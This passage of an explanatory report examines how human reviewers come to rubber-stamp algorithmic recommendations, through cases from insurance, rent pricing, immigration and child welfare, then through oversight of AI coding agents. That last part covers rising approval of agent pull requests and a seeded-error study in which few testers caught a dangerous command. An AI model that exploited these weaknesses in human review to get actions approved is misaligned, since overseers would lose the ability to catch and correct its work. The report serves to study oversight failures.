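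The Estate of Gene B. Lokken's original *Class Action Complaint* (2023) also says that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. Together, the two figures imply that out of 10,000 denials, about 20 would be appealed and 18 of those reversed. They don't show how many of the other 9,980 were wrong.

The 0.2% is doubtful too. It matches a general figure from PBS News Hour, which reported that customers appealed about 0.2% of the more than 49 million denials insurers issued in 2021. It can't be right for decisions to end rehabilitation. Ross and Herman report more than 227,000 fast-track appeals against such decisions by Medicare Advantage plans in 2022. If those were 0.2% of the total, the plans, which had about 31 million members, would have ended rehabilitation more than 113 million times that year.

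Other Medicare Advantage figures cover prior authorisation, in which a plan decides whether to pay before treatment begins. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026) reports 3.2 million denials across the industry in 2023. Patients or providers appealed about 12% of them and won more than 80% of those appeals. ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, reported figures from a congressional committee chair showing that Medicare Advantage members at Cigna, another large insurer, appealed about one denial in five and won about 80% of the time.

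The table shows the lowest and highest share of all denials that could have been wrong in each case, assuming that every denial reversed on appeal was wrong and every denial upheld on appeal was right.

| Denials | Share appealed | Share of appeals that succeeded | Lowest possible share wrong | Highest possible share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figures in the Lokken complaints | 0.2% | 90% | 0.18% | 99.98% |
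| Medicare Advantage prior authorisation, 2023 | 12% | 80% | 10% | 98% |
| Cigna Medicare Advantage prior authorisation | 20% | 80% | 16% | 96% |

The true share of denials that were wrong is probably below the reversal rate, because people are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case. But some patients with strong cases don't appeal, because they are too ill, have no family to help or don't know that they can. Repeated denials can also add several cases to the statistics for one patient. Gloria Bent, whose husband needed rehabilitation after brain surgery, won two appeals against naviHealth within weeks and lost the third.

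A reversal also doesn't directly test the algorithm. nH Predict estimates a length of stay, whereas appeal reviewers decide whether the patient met Medicare's rules when payment stopped. A forecast that is three days off could still lead to a correct denial, and one that is right for the average patient could contribute to a wrong denial. Appeals don't show how often naviHealth paid for days that a patient didn't need.

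If the plaintiffs' 90% figure is correct, nearly all of the denials that patients contested through those channels were reversed, even though a physician had supposedly checked each one. That would suggest the first check was poor, though some reversals might reflect new medical records that arrived before the appeal.

Independent clinicians could estimate the error rate for all denials by judging a random sample that included those nobody appealed. UnitedHealth Group says it offered the plaintiffs records for a random sample of the proposed class and never got an answer. In March, Elkins ordered the company to identify the physicians and case managers involved in decisions about 300 members of the class. The names will help lawyers find witnesses, but somebody would still have to examine the patients' records to estimate an error rate.

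### Cigna's batch denials and its dashboard

In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, a news service, reported that Cigna had built a system called PxDx that its doctors used to reject claims on medical grounds without opening the patient's file. Over two months in 2022, the doctors rejected more than 300,000 payment requests this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to company documents ProPublica obtained. One doctor rejected about 60,000 claims in a month, which would take only 20 hours at that speed.

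A former Cigna doctor, quoted in Becker's *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*, described submitting 50 claims at a time in 10 seconds. That is a fifth of a second per claim, too little time to inspect one. If this account is right, the doctors were signing claims without reviewing them, even though the average suggests they glanced at each one.

Cigna denied that it used the algorithm to reject claims without review, according to Managed Healthcare Executive. Members have sued over PxDx in California, and Potter reported in September 2026 that Cigna was still fighting the case. The speed of the denials can't show how many of them were wrong. If PxDx only applied simple rules correctly, a doctor's inspection might have changed few outcomes, but then the doctor's signature gave patients no additional protection. (Many states require these doctors to review patient files,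 a duty that belongs with the later discussion of the law.)

PxDx is weaker evidence about targets than the naviHealth case because the reporters described a workflow that made mass approval easy, but not a required acceptance rate. If the software makes batch approval the normal way to work, a doctor may approve 50 recommendations at once without any personal incentive to do so.

A second investigation did concern a speed measure. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) describes Debby Day, who reviewed cases at Cigna for 15 years. Nurses sent her cases they thought the company should refuse. Day checked guidelines, studies and medical records before she decided, and completed fewer cases than many of her colleagues. She said her bosses warned her in late 2020 that she might lose her job if she didn't work faster.

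Cigna's dashboards for January and February 2022 included a figure reflecting how quickly each medical director cleared cases. Day said speed had come to affect raises and bonuses. She also said some colleagues kept up by quickly denying requests, which they could do by copying the nurse's wording. "Deny, deny, deny. That's how you hit your numbers," she told the reporters. She retired in 2022 after Cigna put her on a performance improvement programme.

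Cigna called Day a "disgruntled" former employee and denied that its policies encouraged denials, Newser reported. It also denied that the figure was a productivity score and said it considered more than one spreadsheet when assessing productivity. It called the reporters' copy of the dashboard inaccurate but didn't explain what was wrong with it. However, it said the dashboard had caused "inadvertent confusion" and that it was reassessing the dashboard's use.

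The recommendations in Day's cases came from nurses, not an AI system, so her account is evidence about speed targets in general. It is consistent with the patent study, in which hurried examiners favoured the decision that needed no written argument. At Cigna, by Day's account, the nurse had already written the argument for refusing, so denying was quicker. Her account would be easy to test by using Cigna's records to compare how often fast and slow doctors overrode the nurses on similar cases.

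## How do companies and agencies make refusal harder than acceptance?

Debby Day said that denying a request at Cigna was quick because a doctor could copy the nurse's wording. In many review systems, the reviewer can likewise accept a recommendation with one click, but to override it they must write a reason, get a second signature or talk to a supervisor.

Developers can learn from a written reason what the system is missing, and a second signature can stop a careless override. But reviewers have to do this extra work only when they reject a recommendation, and under a speed target, the time it takes counts against them.

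### What an override costs

The reviewer in the earlier example had 400 minutes a day and needed 4 minutes for a careful check, enough for 100 cases. If an override adds 8 minutes for typing a reason and answering a supervisor's questions, each override uses up the time for two other checks. As before, 5% of recommendations are wrong and careful checks catch 80% of those errors, so the reviewer will override about 4 in every 100 recommendations and finish about 93 cases a day instead of 100.

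If the target is 100, the reviewer can meet it by accepting the last 7 cases unread. This does little harm while the system is working well, since the expected number of missed errors rises only from 1 to 1.3. The extra work of overriding does more damage when the system is often wrong and reviewers most need to object. If 20 recommendations in 100 are wrong, overrides take up so much of the day that the reviewer can check only 76 cases and must accept the other 24 unread. The number of missed errors then rises from 4 to about 8.

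The organisation has some reason to weigh the 8 minutes against an override, because the reviewer could have spent them on other cases. At the usual error rate, two more checks in that time would catch 0.08 errors on average, which raises the threshold for a worthwhile override only from 50% to 54%. In the earlier example, the reviewer's personal stake in the target raised it to 75%.

Requiring reviewers to explain refusals discourages some refusals more than others. A reviewer can explain in one line that the system misread an applicant's income, but it takes much longer to explain why a file looks wrong when no single fact settles it. A busy reviewer is therefore most likely to accept the system's recommendation in doubtful cases.

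### Who gets the blame

Even without a speed target, reviewers may avoid overrides because a wrong override is easier to blame on them than a wrong acceptance. The override is recorded under the reviewer's name, often with a typed reason that turned out to be bad. A reviewer who accepts a wrong recommendation can say that it came from the system and that most colleagues would have accepted it too.

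Suppose a reviewer cares only about avoiding blame, and takes full blame for a wrong override but half the blame for a wrong acceptance. If *p* is again the chance that the recommendation is wrong, overriding is safer only when 0.5 × *p* is greater than 1 − *p*, which means *p* is above about 67%. If the reviewer takes only a quarter of the blame for a wrong acceptance, the threshold rises to 80%.

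Medicine provides some experimental evidence for this imbalance. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked US adults to judge, as jurors might, a doctor whose treatment decision had harmed a patient. When an AI had recommended standard care, participants judged the doctor more favourably for accepting its advice than for rejecting it. When the AI had recommended unusual care, rejecting its advice gave the doctor no similar protection. Participants read only short written scenarios, and a manager looking at a dashboard may judge differently from a juror.

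Reviewers can also be blamed for accepting a wrong recommendation. Madeleine Clare Elish, in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator may take the blame despite having had little control over it. This seems most likely after a serious accident, when investigators look for the person who clicked "accept". Most wrong acceptances in a review queue are never investigated. Day to day, reviewers fear the supervisor, who sees every override but may never learn which acceptances were wrong.

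### RealPage's rent recommendations

The most detailed public account of a system that makes refusal harder comes from an antitrust case. RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The US Justice Department sued it in August 2024, alleging that landlords used the software to share confidential data and align their prices instead of competing. The department's *United States of America et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al* (2025) reprints the amended complaint, which has a section on how RealPage got landlords to follow its recommendations. No trial has tested these allegations, though many of them include quotations from RealPage's documents and staff.

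The reviewer in this case is the landlord's property manager. Every morning, two RealPage products, AIRM and YieldStar, recommend a rent for each floor plan (a group of similar apartments in a building). The manager can accept the recommendation, keep the previous day's rent or enter a different one, and RealPage asks for an answer by 9:30 a.m.

According to the complaint, a manager can accept every recommendation at once but can't refuse them in bulk. Each refusal needs "specific business commentary", and keeping yesterday's rent counts as a refusal. A manager with 12 floor plans would therefore have to write 12 explanations to leave every rent unchanged.

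RealPage also limited the reasons managers could give for refusing a recommended price. The Department of Justice says the company told them to cite something the model couldn't account for, such as nearby construction or renovations in the building, and not just a preference for another price. This rule is sensible if the model correctly weighs the information it has. But if the model has misjudged local demand, a manager who notices may not have an acceptable reason to refuse.

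The explanation then goes to a pricing advisor. This is usually a RealPage employee, although some landlords have their own revenue managers, whom RealPage trains and certifies. If the advisor disagrees with the property manager, the dispute goes to the landlord's regional manager, typically the property manager's boss. The same happens when the property manager wants to lower a rent that the model recommends raising. Property managers can avoid a conversation with their boss by accepting the recommendation.

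One client complained that it was "almost like we made it hard to do anything but" accept. Another valued the arrangement because it stopped property managers from acting on emotion. A landlord could reasonably want this, since a manager anxious about an empty apartment may cut the rent too soon.

Landlords who used the advisory service also agreed to judge the software by revenue growth rather than occupancy, and to change leasing agents' commissions to suit that goal. A manager who wanted to lower a rent to fill apartments would therefore be arguing for occupancy, which the landlord had agreed not to use as its main measure of success. The complaint doesn't describe a required acceptance rate for individual managers, so this isn't an adherence target like naviHealth's.

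#### Accepting without a reviewer

Auto-accept goes further by letting the software apply a recommendation without anyone approving it. According to the complaint, it covered changes of up to 3% in a day and 8% in a week by default. On a rent of $2,000, that is $60 a day and $160 a week. Landlords could change the limits or turn the feature off.

They could also choose partial auto-accept, which applies a recommended change up to the daily limit. If the software recommends a 5% increase and the limit is 4%, the rent goes up by 4%.

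RealPage told staff in internal guidance to confirm that auto-accept was on when a new client joined. Its training described building enough trust that clients would eventually accept all recommendations. If a landlord didn't want the feature, advisors were to suggest turning it on with limits of 0%, so that it would never accept a change. According to the complaint, this let the advisor move from arguing about whether to use auto-accept to persuading the landlord to widen the limits.

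Auto-accept removes the reviewer, so it isn't rubber-stamping in the usual sense. It can be reasonable for small price changes, and it is at least more honest than having a manager click "accept" on changes that nobody reads. The danger is that a landlord may still think of its property managers as a check on the software, even though they no longer make most of the decisions under these settings.

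#### How often did landlords accept?

RealPage counts a recommendation as accepted if the final price for the floor plan is within 1% of the recommended price. According to the complaint, the average acceptance rate for new leases by that definition was between 40% and 50% from January 2017 to June 2023. Nearly 60% of final prices were within 2.5% of the recommendation, and more than 85% were within 5%.

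The Department of Justice argues that the narrow definition of acceptance understates the software's influence, since a manager can move a rent most of the way towards the recommendation without it counting as an acceptance. One RealPage employee also thought the gap between the recommended and final prices was a better measure. But the wider definitions can overstate influence, because a manager might have chosen a similar rent without seeing the recommendation.

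Some examples with a $2,000 rent show how little the 1% rule reveals about what a manager did.

| Recommended rent | What happens | Final rent | Gap from recommendation | Counts as accepted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2,016 | Manager refuses and keeps yesterday's rent | $2,000 | 0.8% | Yes |
| $2,100 | Partial auto-accept with a 4% limit | $2,080 | 1.0% | Yes |
| $2,100 | Partial auto-accept with a 3% limit | $2,060 | 1.9% | No |

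In the first row, a manager who refused the recommendation counts as having accepted it. In the last, the software raised the rent as far as the landlord's settings allowed, but the result counts as a rejection. (The gap in the second row is just under 1% before rounding.)

The complaint also has no comparison group, so we can't tell from its figures how much the extra work of refusing mattered. Landlords ended up more than 1% away from the recommendation at least half the time, so the design didn't prevent disagreement, but they might have disagreed more often if refusing had been as easy as accepting.

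#### RealPage's reply

In June 2024, two months before the department sued, RealPage (2024) defended its software in response to earlier lawsuits and press reports. It said customers "always have 100% discretion to accept or reject software price recommendations" and are never punished for declining them. It added that acceptance rates varied widely and were "far lower than has been falsely alleged".

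The department's figures partly support RealPage on the last point. ProPublica reported in 2022, citing former employees, that landlords adopted as many as 90% of the recommendations. The department's average of 40% to 50% is far below that, at least by RealPage's definition.

RealPage's claim about discretion is harder to assess because its customer is the landlord, while the reviewer is one of the landlord's employees. A landlord can be completely free to reject recommendations and still require its property managers to defend every refusal to their boss. Even if RealPage is right that it never punished a customer for declining a recommendation, property managers may not have felt free to decline one.

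### What the RealPage settlement changes

RealPage and the Justice Department filed a proposed settlement on 24 November 2025. Most of it concerns the use of competitors' confidential data, but several clauses cover how landlords accept or refuse recommendations. RealPage admitted no wrongdoing. Its lawyer, Stephen Weissman, said the settlement endorsed the legality of the company's "prior and planned product changes", according to National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit*.

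| Feature in the complaint | What the proposed settlement says |
|---|---|
| Bulk acceptance, but a separate written reason for each refusal | The product may not prohibit, discourage or impede an override "in any way". Landlords may still keep records of why they refused. |
| Auto-accept with default limits of 3% a day and 8% a week | RealPage may offer auto-accept only if each user sets the limits individually. |
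| Pricing advisors who encourage acceptance | RealPage may not reward customers for accepting, or reward its own staff for getting them to accept. Advisors may still discuss prices using public data or the client's own data. |
| Disputes that go to the property manager's boss | The settlement has no separate rule on this, but the ban on impeding overrides could cover it. |

The ban on impeding overrides is broad, but the exception for records leaves some doubt about whether RealPage can require written reasons. A compulsory text box that appears only when a manager refuses would seem to impede refusal, though an optional one probably wouldn't. If a landlord told its staff to fill in the optional box every time they refused, they would be doing the same work as before, but for their employer instead of RealPage.

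These clauses restrict RealPage's products and incentives, but they don't stop a landlord from setting its own acceptance target or requiring a supervisor to approve overrides. The department aimed to make landlords set prices independently of one another, which is different from protecting an employee's freedom to disagree with the software.

The Department of Justice's settlement with RealPage is now in force. The department received eight public comments and stood by the terms in *United States et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al* (2026), published on 8 May. Dixon (2026) reported in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit* on 19 May that a federal judge in North Carolina had approved the settlement. A July court filing by the Department of Justice (2026) refers to the final judgment as already entered.

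The proposed judgment gave RealPage 180 days from an interim court order to change the product features, but the ban on incentives applied as soon as the court entered that order. The judgment would last seven years, though the department could end it after four. For the first three years, a monitor would inspect RealPage's records and code.

A group of states has argued that the federal settlement with RealPage doesn't resolve their own claims (Law360, *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*). In a separate class action by renters, a federal court in Tennessee approved settlements worth nearly $360 million in October 2026 (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*).

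RealPage's records from before and after the changes could help show how much the effort of refusing affected acceptance. But the settlement also changes the data behind the recommendations, so if managers began to refuse more often, it could be because refusing was easier or because the recommendations were worse.

### The Home Office's immigration tool

Public agencies can create the same imbalance even when no vendor profits from acceptance. The UK Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to recommend which cases immigration enforcement officials should look at and what they should do next. The campaign group Privacy International obtained training manuals and other internal documents about IPIC through freedom of information requests and published them in 2024.

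The Guardian reported that, according to manuals for a Home Office tool, officials have to tick boxes and write an explanation when they reject a recommendation. To accept one, they click "accept" and confirm that other Home Office systems are up to date, without having to explain their decision. Privacy International said it feared this would lead officials to rubber-stamp the tool's recommendations.

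The Home Office said that a caseworker reviews every recommendation individually and on its merits. It describes IPIC as a rules-based tool that helps staff organise their work. A recommendation to look at one file before another is much less serious than a decision to remove someone from the country, but people whose cases come up sooner may face enforcement sooner.

The manuals show how much work each answer takes, but they can't show whether officials accept recommendations they disagree with. The design also makes this harder to find out later. An official who reads a file for twenty minutes and agrees with the tool leaves much the same record as one who clicks "accept" without reading anything, because neither has to give a reason. If both answers required the same short explanation, the Home Office would have something to compare. (Making the two answers equally costly is one of the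 remedies discussed later.)

### Child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County

When someone calls the hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, to report suspected child abuse or neglect, a call screener decides whether to send an investigator. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool uses county records to give the case a risk score from 1 to 20. Since 2016, the default for the highest scores has been to investigate, and a screener who disagrees needs a supervisor's approval.

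Blame probably has a large effect on whether screeners follow the tool, but whether it favours acceptance depends on the score. If a screener overrides a high score and the child is later hurt, the record will show that a named person dismissed the tool's warning. If the screener follows the score and the investigation finds nothing, the family will have been through a frightening experience, but few people will blame the screener. With a low score, the fear of missing abuse may push the screener to override the tool and investigate anyway.

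For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues observed and interviewed staff who used the tool. The workers said the agency pressured them over how often they overrode it. They also saw a mismatch between what the tool predicts and what they had to decide. The score predicts the longer-term risk of serious outcomes, while a screener has to consider whether the call describes a child who needs help now.

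The override rate is a poor measure of a screener's work because the tool estimates a family's long-term risk, while the screener decides whether to investigate a particular call. A family with a long history in county records might get a high score after a call about something trivial. The screener could think the score is fair and see no reason to investigate the call. The agency would still count that decision as a disagreement with the tool.

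The interviews show that staff felt pressure, but not how many decisions it changed. A technical fault provides some evidence that screeners kept using their judgement. For a time, the software miscalculated some of the tool's inputs, so screeners unknowingly saw scores that were too high or too low. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later calculated the correct scores and compared them with the screeners' decisions.

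Screeners were less likely to follow the tool when the displayed score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. They had other information, including what the caller had said and the family's records, and apparently gave it enough weight to disagree with some of the wrong scores.

This evidence from real, high-stakes decisions is encouraging, and it counts against the idea that people will accept almost anything once refusing takes extra work. The approval step may still have done harm. De-Arteaga and colleagues had no comparison group of screeners who could override the highest scores without asking a supervisor, and such a group might have rejected more of the wrong ones. Their data also came from before the interviews, so they don't show how screeners behaved under the pressure that workers later described.

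## Does the same thing happen when people check the work of AI agents?

The Allegheny screeners could spot some of the tool's mistakes because they had information the tool lacked. An AI agent carries out a task in many steps by itself, for instance by editing files and running commands. People who check an agent's work often have less information than the screeners had, and may see little apart from what the agent produced.

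Most of the evidence comes from software development, where developers were checking each other's work long before AI. To change a program, a developer opens a pull request, which is a set of proposed changes. A reviewer, usually another developer, reads it and can comment on particular lines. The reviewer then approves the request, asks for changes or only leaves comments. After approval, someone merges the changes into the program. When an AI agent writes the code, the pull request is the recommendation, and asking for changes is the closest equivalent to overriding it.

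### Why AI-written code lengthens the queue

The software engineer Osmani (2026) points out in *Agentic Code Review* that code review used to keep up because a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior one could write it. An agent can write a thousand lines in under a minute, and people read no faster than before. Each line may also take longer to check. One developer Osmani quotes described being "the first human being to ever lay eyes on this code". A human author can explain why they made a change, but most tools discard the agent's reasoning once the code is finished, so the reviewer has to work out what the change was for.

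*Scaling Code Reviews*, by Appajodu and Boyapati, reports that the volume of code at the software company Salesforce rose by about 30%, and that pull requests regularly exceeded 20 files and 1,000 lines. Requests waited longer for review each quarter. But the time reviewers spent on the largest requests levelled off or fell, which Appajodu and Boyapati took as a sign that reviewers were no longer properly engaging with them. They give no figures for this, and they were introducing an in-house tool meant to fix the problem.

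Faros AI, a company that sells software for measuring engineering teams, tracked 22,000 developers as their teams went from low to high AI use. Osmani reports that the median review took 441.5% longer and that merges with no review rose by 31.3%. The rise in unreviewed merges may be less serious than it sounds. If 31.3% is the increase in their share of all merges, that share could have gone from 10% to 13%, for example. If it is the increase in their number, some of it reflects the larger number of pull requests.

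AI labs have the same problem. Osmani writes that Anthropic told customers its automated code reviewer had raised the share of Anthropic's pull requests that got a substantive review from 16% to 54%. Before that, more than four in five apparently got a cursory review or none. The 54% includes reviews by software, so it doesn't show that Anthropic's staff began to read more closely.

Unlike loan reviewers, open-source maintainers, who look after publicly available code, can leave a pull request unanswered, which keeps the code out of the program. Osmani cites a 2026 paper in which abandonment by reviewers accounted for 38% of the agents' rejected pull requests. Reviewers who are short of time are less likely to approve a case when ignoring it has the same effect as refusing it.

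### What 400 reviewers did over seven months

*Habituation at the Gate* is the most direct study of whether people become more lenient with agents' code. It covers public projects on the code-hosting site GitHub during seven months of 2025. Most of the code came from the agents GitHub Copilot, Devin, OpenAI Codex and Cursor. The researchers selected 400 people who had each reviewed at least 10 pull requests from agents and had written 11,429 reviews in total. They then compared the earliest tenth of each person's reviews with the latest tenth.

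| | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Asked for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Only commented | 60.9% | 52.0% |
| Line comments per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

Comparing the first and second halves of each person's reviews gives a smaller rise in approvals, from 30.1% to 36.8%, because each half averages over a gradual change. Over time, about 52% of the reviewers approved more often, 28% approved less often and the rest didn't change.

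The researchers also collected reviews of 6,618 pull requests that people had written for the same projects. In January 2025, reviewers approved agents' code less often than human code (30.7% against 37.8%). By June, approval of human code had fallen to 29.1%, and approval of agents' code was about 10 points higher. This makes it unlikely that reviewers had become more lenient about everything. However, the comparison is between two overlapping groups rather than the same individuals over time, because only 26 people had reviewed enough of the agents' code in both periods. The human code may also have become harder to approve if developers gave their easier jobs to agents.

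#### Trust, workload or habit?

The researchers consider three explanations: reviewers learned that the agents were good, they became more inclined to approve as their workload grew, or they got used to approving and stopped looking closely. The researchers favour the third but don't rule out the others.

Some evidence supports workload as an explanation. The median time from a pull request opening to its review rose from 3.9 hours in the first half to 13.5 hours in the second. These times include nights, weekends and time in the queue, so reviewers may have had a bigger backlog while spending less time on each request. But the link between longer waits and approval was weak enough that it could be due to chance.

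Comments fell as approvals rose, and fell most among the people whose approval rates rose most. This is the main argument for habituation, but it is weaker evidence than it looks, because someone who approves a change usually has fewer complaints to write down, whatever the reason for the approval. If approvals came with no line comments at all, the remaining reviews would average 1.40 comments each in the first tenth (1.01 ÷ 0.721) and 1.37 in the last (0.79 ÷ 0.576). Nearly all of the 22% fall in comments would then come from the increase in approvals, and people who didn't approve would have written about as many comments as before. Some approvals do include comments, so the real figures will differ. The researchers could test this explanation by counting comments separately for each kind of review.

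Reviewers may have come to trust the agents more because the agents' code improved. This is hard to rule out because the study has no direct measure of code quality, and all four agents were updated in 2025. The typical pull request didn't get smaller, so the changes weren't obviously getting simpler, but the code could have improved without getting shorter.

The researchers tried to separate the two by checking whether approval rose with the date, as it would if the agents were improving, or with the number of reviews a person had done. It rose with experience and hardly at all with the date. But each reviewer gains experience as time passes, and half of the reviewers had done 17 reviews or fewer, which isn't much data for distinguishing the effect of experience from that of the date. Experience could also improve the code itself, because some reviewers probably gave the agents their tasks,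 and people learn which tasks an agent does well and how to describe them.

Reviewers approved more, but the study doesn't show whether they were wrong to. To find out, researchers would have to follow the approved changes and count how many caused bugs or had to be undone. Agents have become much better since mid-2025, so a further rise in approvals since then could well be justified.

The study didn't measure targets either, but it can help a manager interpret the effects of one. Suppose a company introduces coding agents and an acceptance target in the same month, and approvals rise by 10 points over the next half-year. The target may look like the cause. The GitHub reviewers changed by a similar amount with no such target on record, so the company would need a comparison team that used the same agents without one. (The paper also recommends rotating reviewers and auditing long runs of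 approvals, which are remedies for a later section.)

### Targets for using AI

The targets that software firms have made public mostly reward staff for using AI, not for approving its output. Firms often measure this use in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads or writes.

Amazon staff reportedly ran agents on meaningless tasks to climb Kirorank, an unofficial internal leaderboard that the company closed in May 2026 (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing*). At Meta, an employee built a leaderboard that covered more than 85,000 colleagues and gave the heaviest users titles such as "Token Legend". Huxiu's *当Token成为绩效，员工被赶进新赛马场* (2026), a Chinese article that draws on American press reports, says the top user used about 281 billion tokens in 30 days. That is more than 9 billion a day, and nobody could have read more than a tiny fraction of them.

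Neither leaderboard was an official target, but staff had reason to take them seriously. Huxiu reports that Meta's head of personnel had told employees "AI-driven impact" would be a focus of their 2026 evaluations. Twenty-six employees have since sued, alleging that the company factored AI use into its layoff decisions and kept measuring it while people were on medical or parental leave.

A usage target can help at first by getting people to try a tool. Gong and colleagues found that at the medical-device company where employees padded their queries to reach a monthly target, only 14.8% of staff had tried the AI assistant before the target was introduced. Another 31.2% tried it in the first month afterwards.

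Usage targets affect review because the person who gets credit for using AI often isn't the one who has to read what it writes. Shopify's chief executive, Tobias Lütke, had told staff that embracing AI was "a baseline expectation". Osmonbekov writes that in September 2026 Lütke complained about "slop grenades", meaning AI-generated emails and code that leave colleagues with more to check.

#### Amazon's memo on its own metrics

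Amazon sent its engineers new guidance in October 2026. In *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, Terkowitz (2026) admits that the company has used token counts, adoption of AI tools, and the number of code changes and reviews as metrics because long-term results are slow and hard to measure. He calls these metrics "deeply flawed" and warns that they could do harm if used as targets. Requiring engineers to complete a certain number of reviews would set a speed target for their reviewing.

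The memo also gives engineers some protection if they disagree. Under it, an engineer whose work doesn't benefit from AI should document why and take it to a manager. Terkowitz calls this "a finding, not a failing", which is close to giving engineers permission to override.

But Amazon still uses the numbers. Terkowitz argues that they correlate well with results, Osmonbekov reports, and he encourages managers to compare the lightest and heaviest AI users on their teams and ask whether the heaviest users' output has really grown. An engineer among the lightest users might still reasonably feel that using more AI would be safer than explaining why they use so little.

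Comparing heavy and light users can also mislead the manager. According to Osmani, the code-analysis firm GitClear found that people who used AI daily produced about four times as much code as non-users, but only about 12% more than they themselves had produced a year earlier. The fourfold gap probably exists partly because stronger developers took up AI first. Similarly, in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic tells customers that business users who adopted the feature ship about 25% more pull requests, but these users may have been busier developers to begin with.

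#### Merged changes and accepted suggestions

Counting merged changes puts pressure on reviewers to hurry, even if nobody measures the reviews. Suppose two developers on a team each open 10 pull requests a week and review each other's. A careful review takes an hour and a quick look takes 10 minutes. If both switch to quick looks, each saves more than eight hours a week, which they can use to open more pull requests. Both counts go up, and neither developer has a reason to be the first to slow down. The harm comes later, when a bug reaches customers, and may fall on somebody else.

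Vendors of coding assistants also present the share of suggestions that developers accept as a sign of productivity. A suggestion is usually one or a few lines of code that appear as the developer types, and one keypress accepts it. It still counts as accepted if the developer rewrites or deletes it a minute later. Developers could therefore easily meet a target for this rate without lowering the quality of the program, by accepting every suggestion and then fixing the code. This makes the acceptance rate a poor measure of productivity, but a target for it is less dangerous than a required approval rate for finished changes, which may not be checked again after approval.

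### Outages and sign-off rules at Amazon

In 2025, TechSpot's *Like an assembly line* described Amazon engineers who felt squeezed by AI-driven work and felt like bystanders in their own jobs, while chief executive Andy Jassy was urging the company to move faster. In March 2026, after several outages on Amazon's shopping site, the Financial Times reported that a senior vice-president wanted more senior engineers to sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level staff. Amazon told Rogelberg that it had no such requirement (*‘Proceed with caution’*, 2026).

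The two sides also disagree about the cause of the outages. According to Fortune (2026), the Financial Times had seen an internal document that listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, and a later version without that phrase. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. GeekWire reported that Amazon had earlier blamed a December 2025 disruption at its cloud business on an engineer's mistake in setting access permissions, not on its AI coding tool.

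Even by Amazon's account, review failed in the one AI-related incident. An AI tool drew inaccurate advice from an outdated internal wiki, and an engineer followed it. We don't know whether the engineer was in a hurry, had come to trust the tool or had no easy way to check the advice, so the incident can't be used as evidence about targets.

A second reader, as in the disputed sign-off rule, would catch some mistakes, but senior engineers are usually the reviewers in the shortest supply. At Salesforce, they were already switching between several large AI-assisted changes every day. Unless a company takes other work away from them, an extra signature may just add another quick approval.

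### How often do people approve an agent's actions?

Many agents also ask for approval while they work. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, can ask the user for permission before it runs a command. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to figures Anthropic published in August 2026.

The company suspects that many users approve commands without reading them, but the 97% approval rate alone isn't evidence of this. If only one command in a thousand were dangerous, a reviewer who caught every dangerous command and rejected nothing else would approve 99.9%. The figure also excludes commands that users have told the agent to run without asking. By June 2026, nearly half of the active users of the command-line version had written rules to approve some commands automatically, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with approval requests turned off.

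Anthropic also ran a much more informative experiment with seeded errors. It hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which did nothing if approved. Only 143 testers rejected it, a catch rate of 13.6%.

Testers caught the dangerous command about 17% of the time early in a session and about 5% of the time after 50 or more requests. Better work by the agent can't explain these approvals, as it could in the GitHub study, because the command was plainly dangerous whenever it appeared. The testers may well have learned that the earlier requests were safe, but they could have rejected this one just by reading it. Some of the drop could still come from differences between people, because those who clicked through quickly would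 have reached their fiftieth request sooner.

Real users might do better, because the testers were in an environment built for the study and had none of their own files to lose. Anthropic also published the result to support replacing most of these requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that people do the job badly. Even so, the catch rate would have to be much higher for the requests to be a reliable safeguard.

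Users are much less compliant when Claude Code shows them a plan before it starts work, rejecting 39% of plans. This rate isn't directly comparable to the one for permission requests, since users may reject a sound plan because they want something different, but rarely have such a preference about a single command. Still, the same population of users will disagree with an agent quite often. A plan comes before the work begins and describes something the user cares about, while a permission request interrupts them about a detail, perhaps after dozens of other requests that day.

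Nobody set these users a target. Their wish to get on with the job was apparently enough to have the same effect, and an employer who counted merged changes would add to that pressure.

### People who rate model outputs against a timer

AI developers also pay people to judge what their models write. In a typical task, a rater sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. The developer then trains the model on many of these choices so that it produces the kind of answer raters prefer. A mistake that many raters share can therefore affect the model's answers to everyone, whereas a loan reviewer's mistake affects one applicant.

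Some contractors give raters an estimated time for each task. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, from the union Communications Workers of America, draws on 15 interviews and a survey of 160 US data workers, who train and test AI systems. More than half of those with a set time per task said it was often too short to do the task accurately. Median pay was $15 an hour, and only 30% said they were paid while waiting for tasks, so many probably couldn't afford to lose work by being slow.

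The survey measured workers' opinions, not the accuracy of their ratings, and a small union survey may attract people who are unhappy with their jobs. According to the Communications Workers of America, 87% of respondents also said they regularly got tasks for which they didn't have adequate training. More time wouldn't solve that problem, because a rater who doesn't know any chemistry can't judge a chemistry answer even with an extra five minutes.

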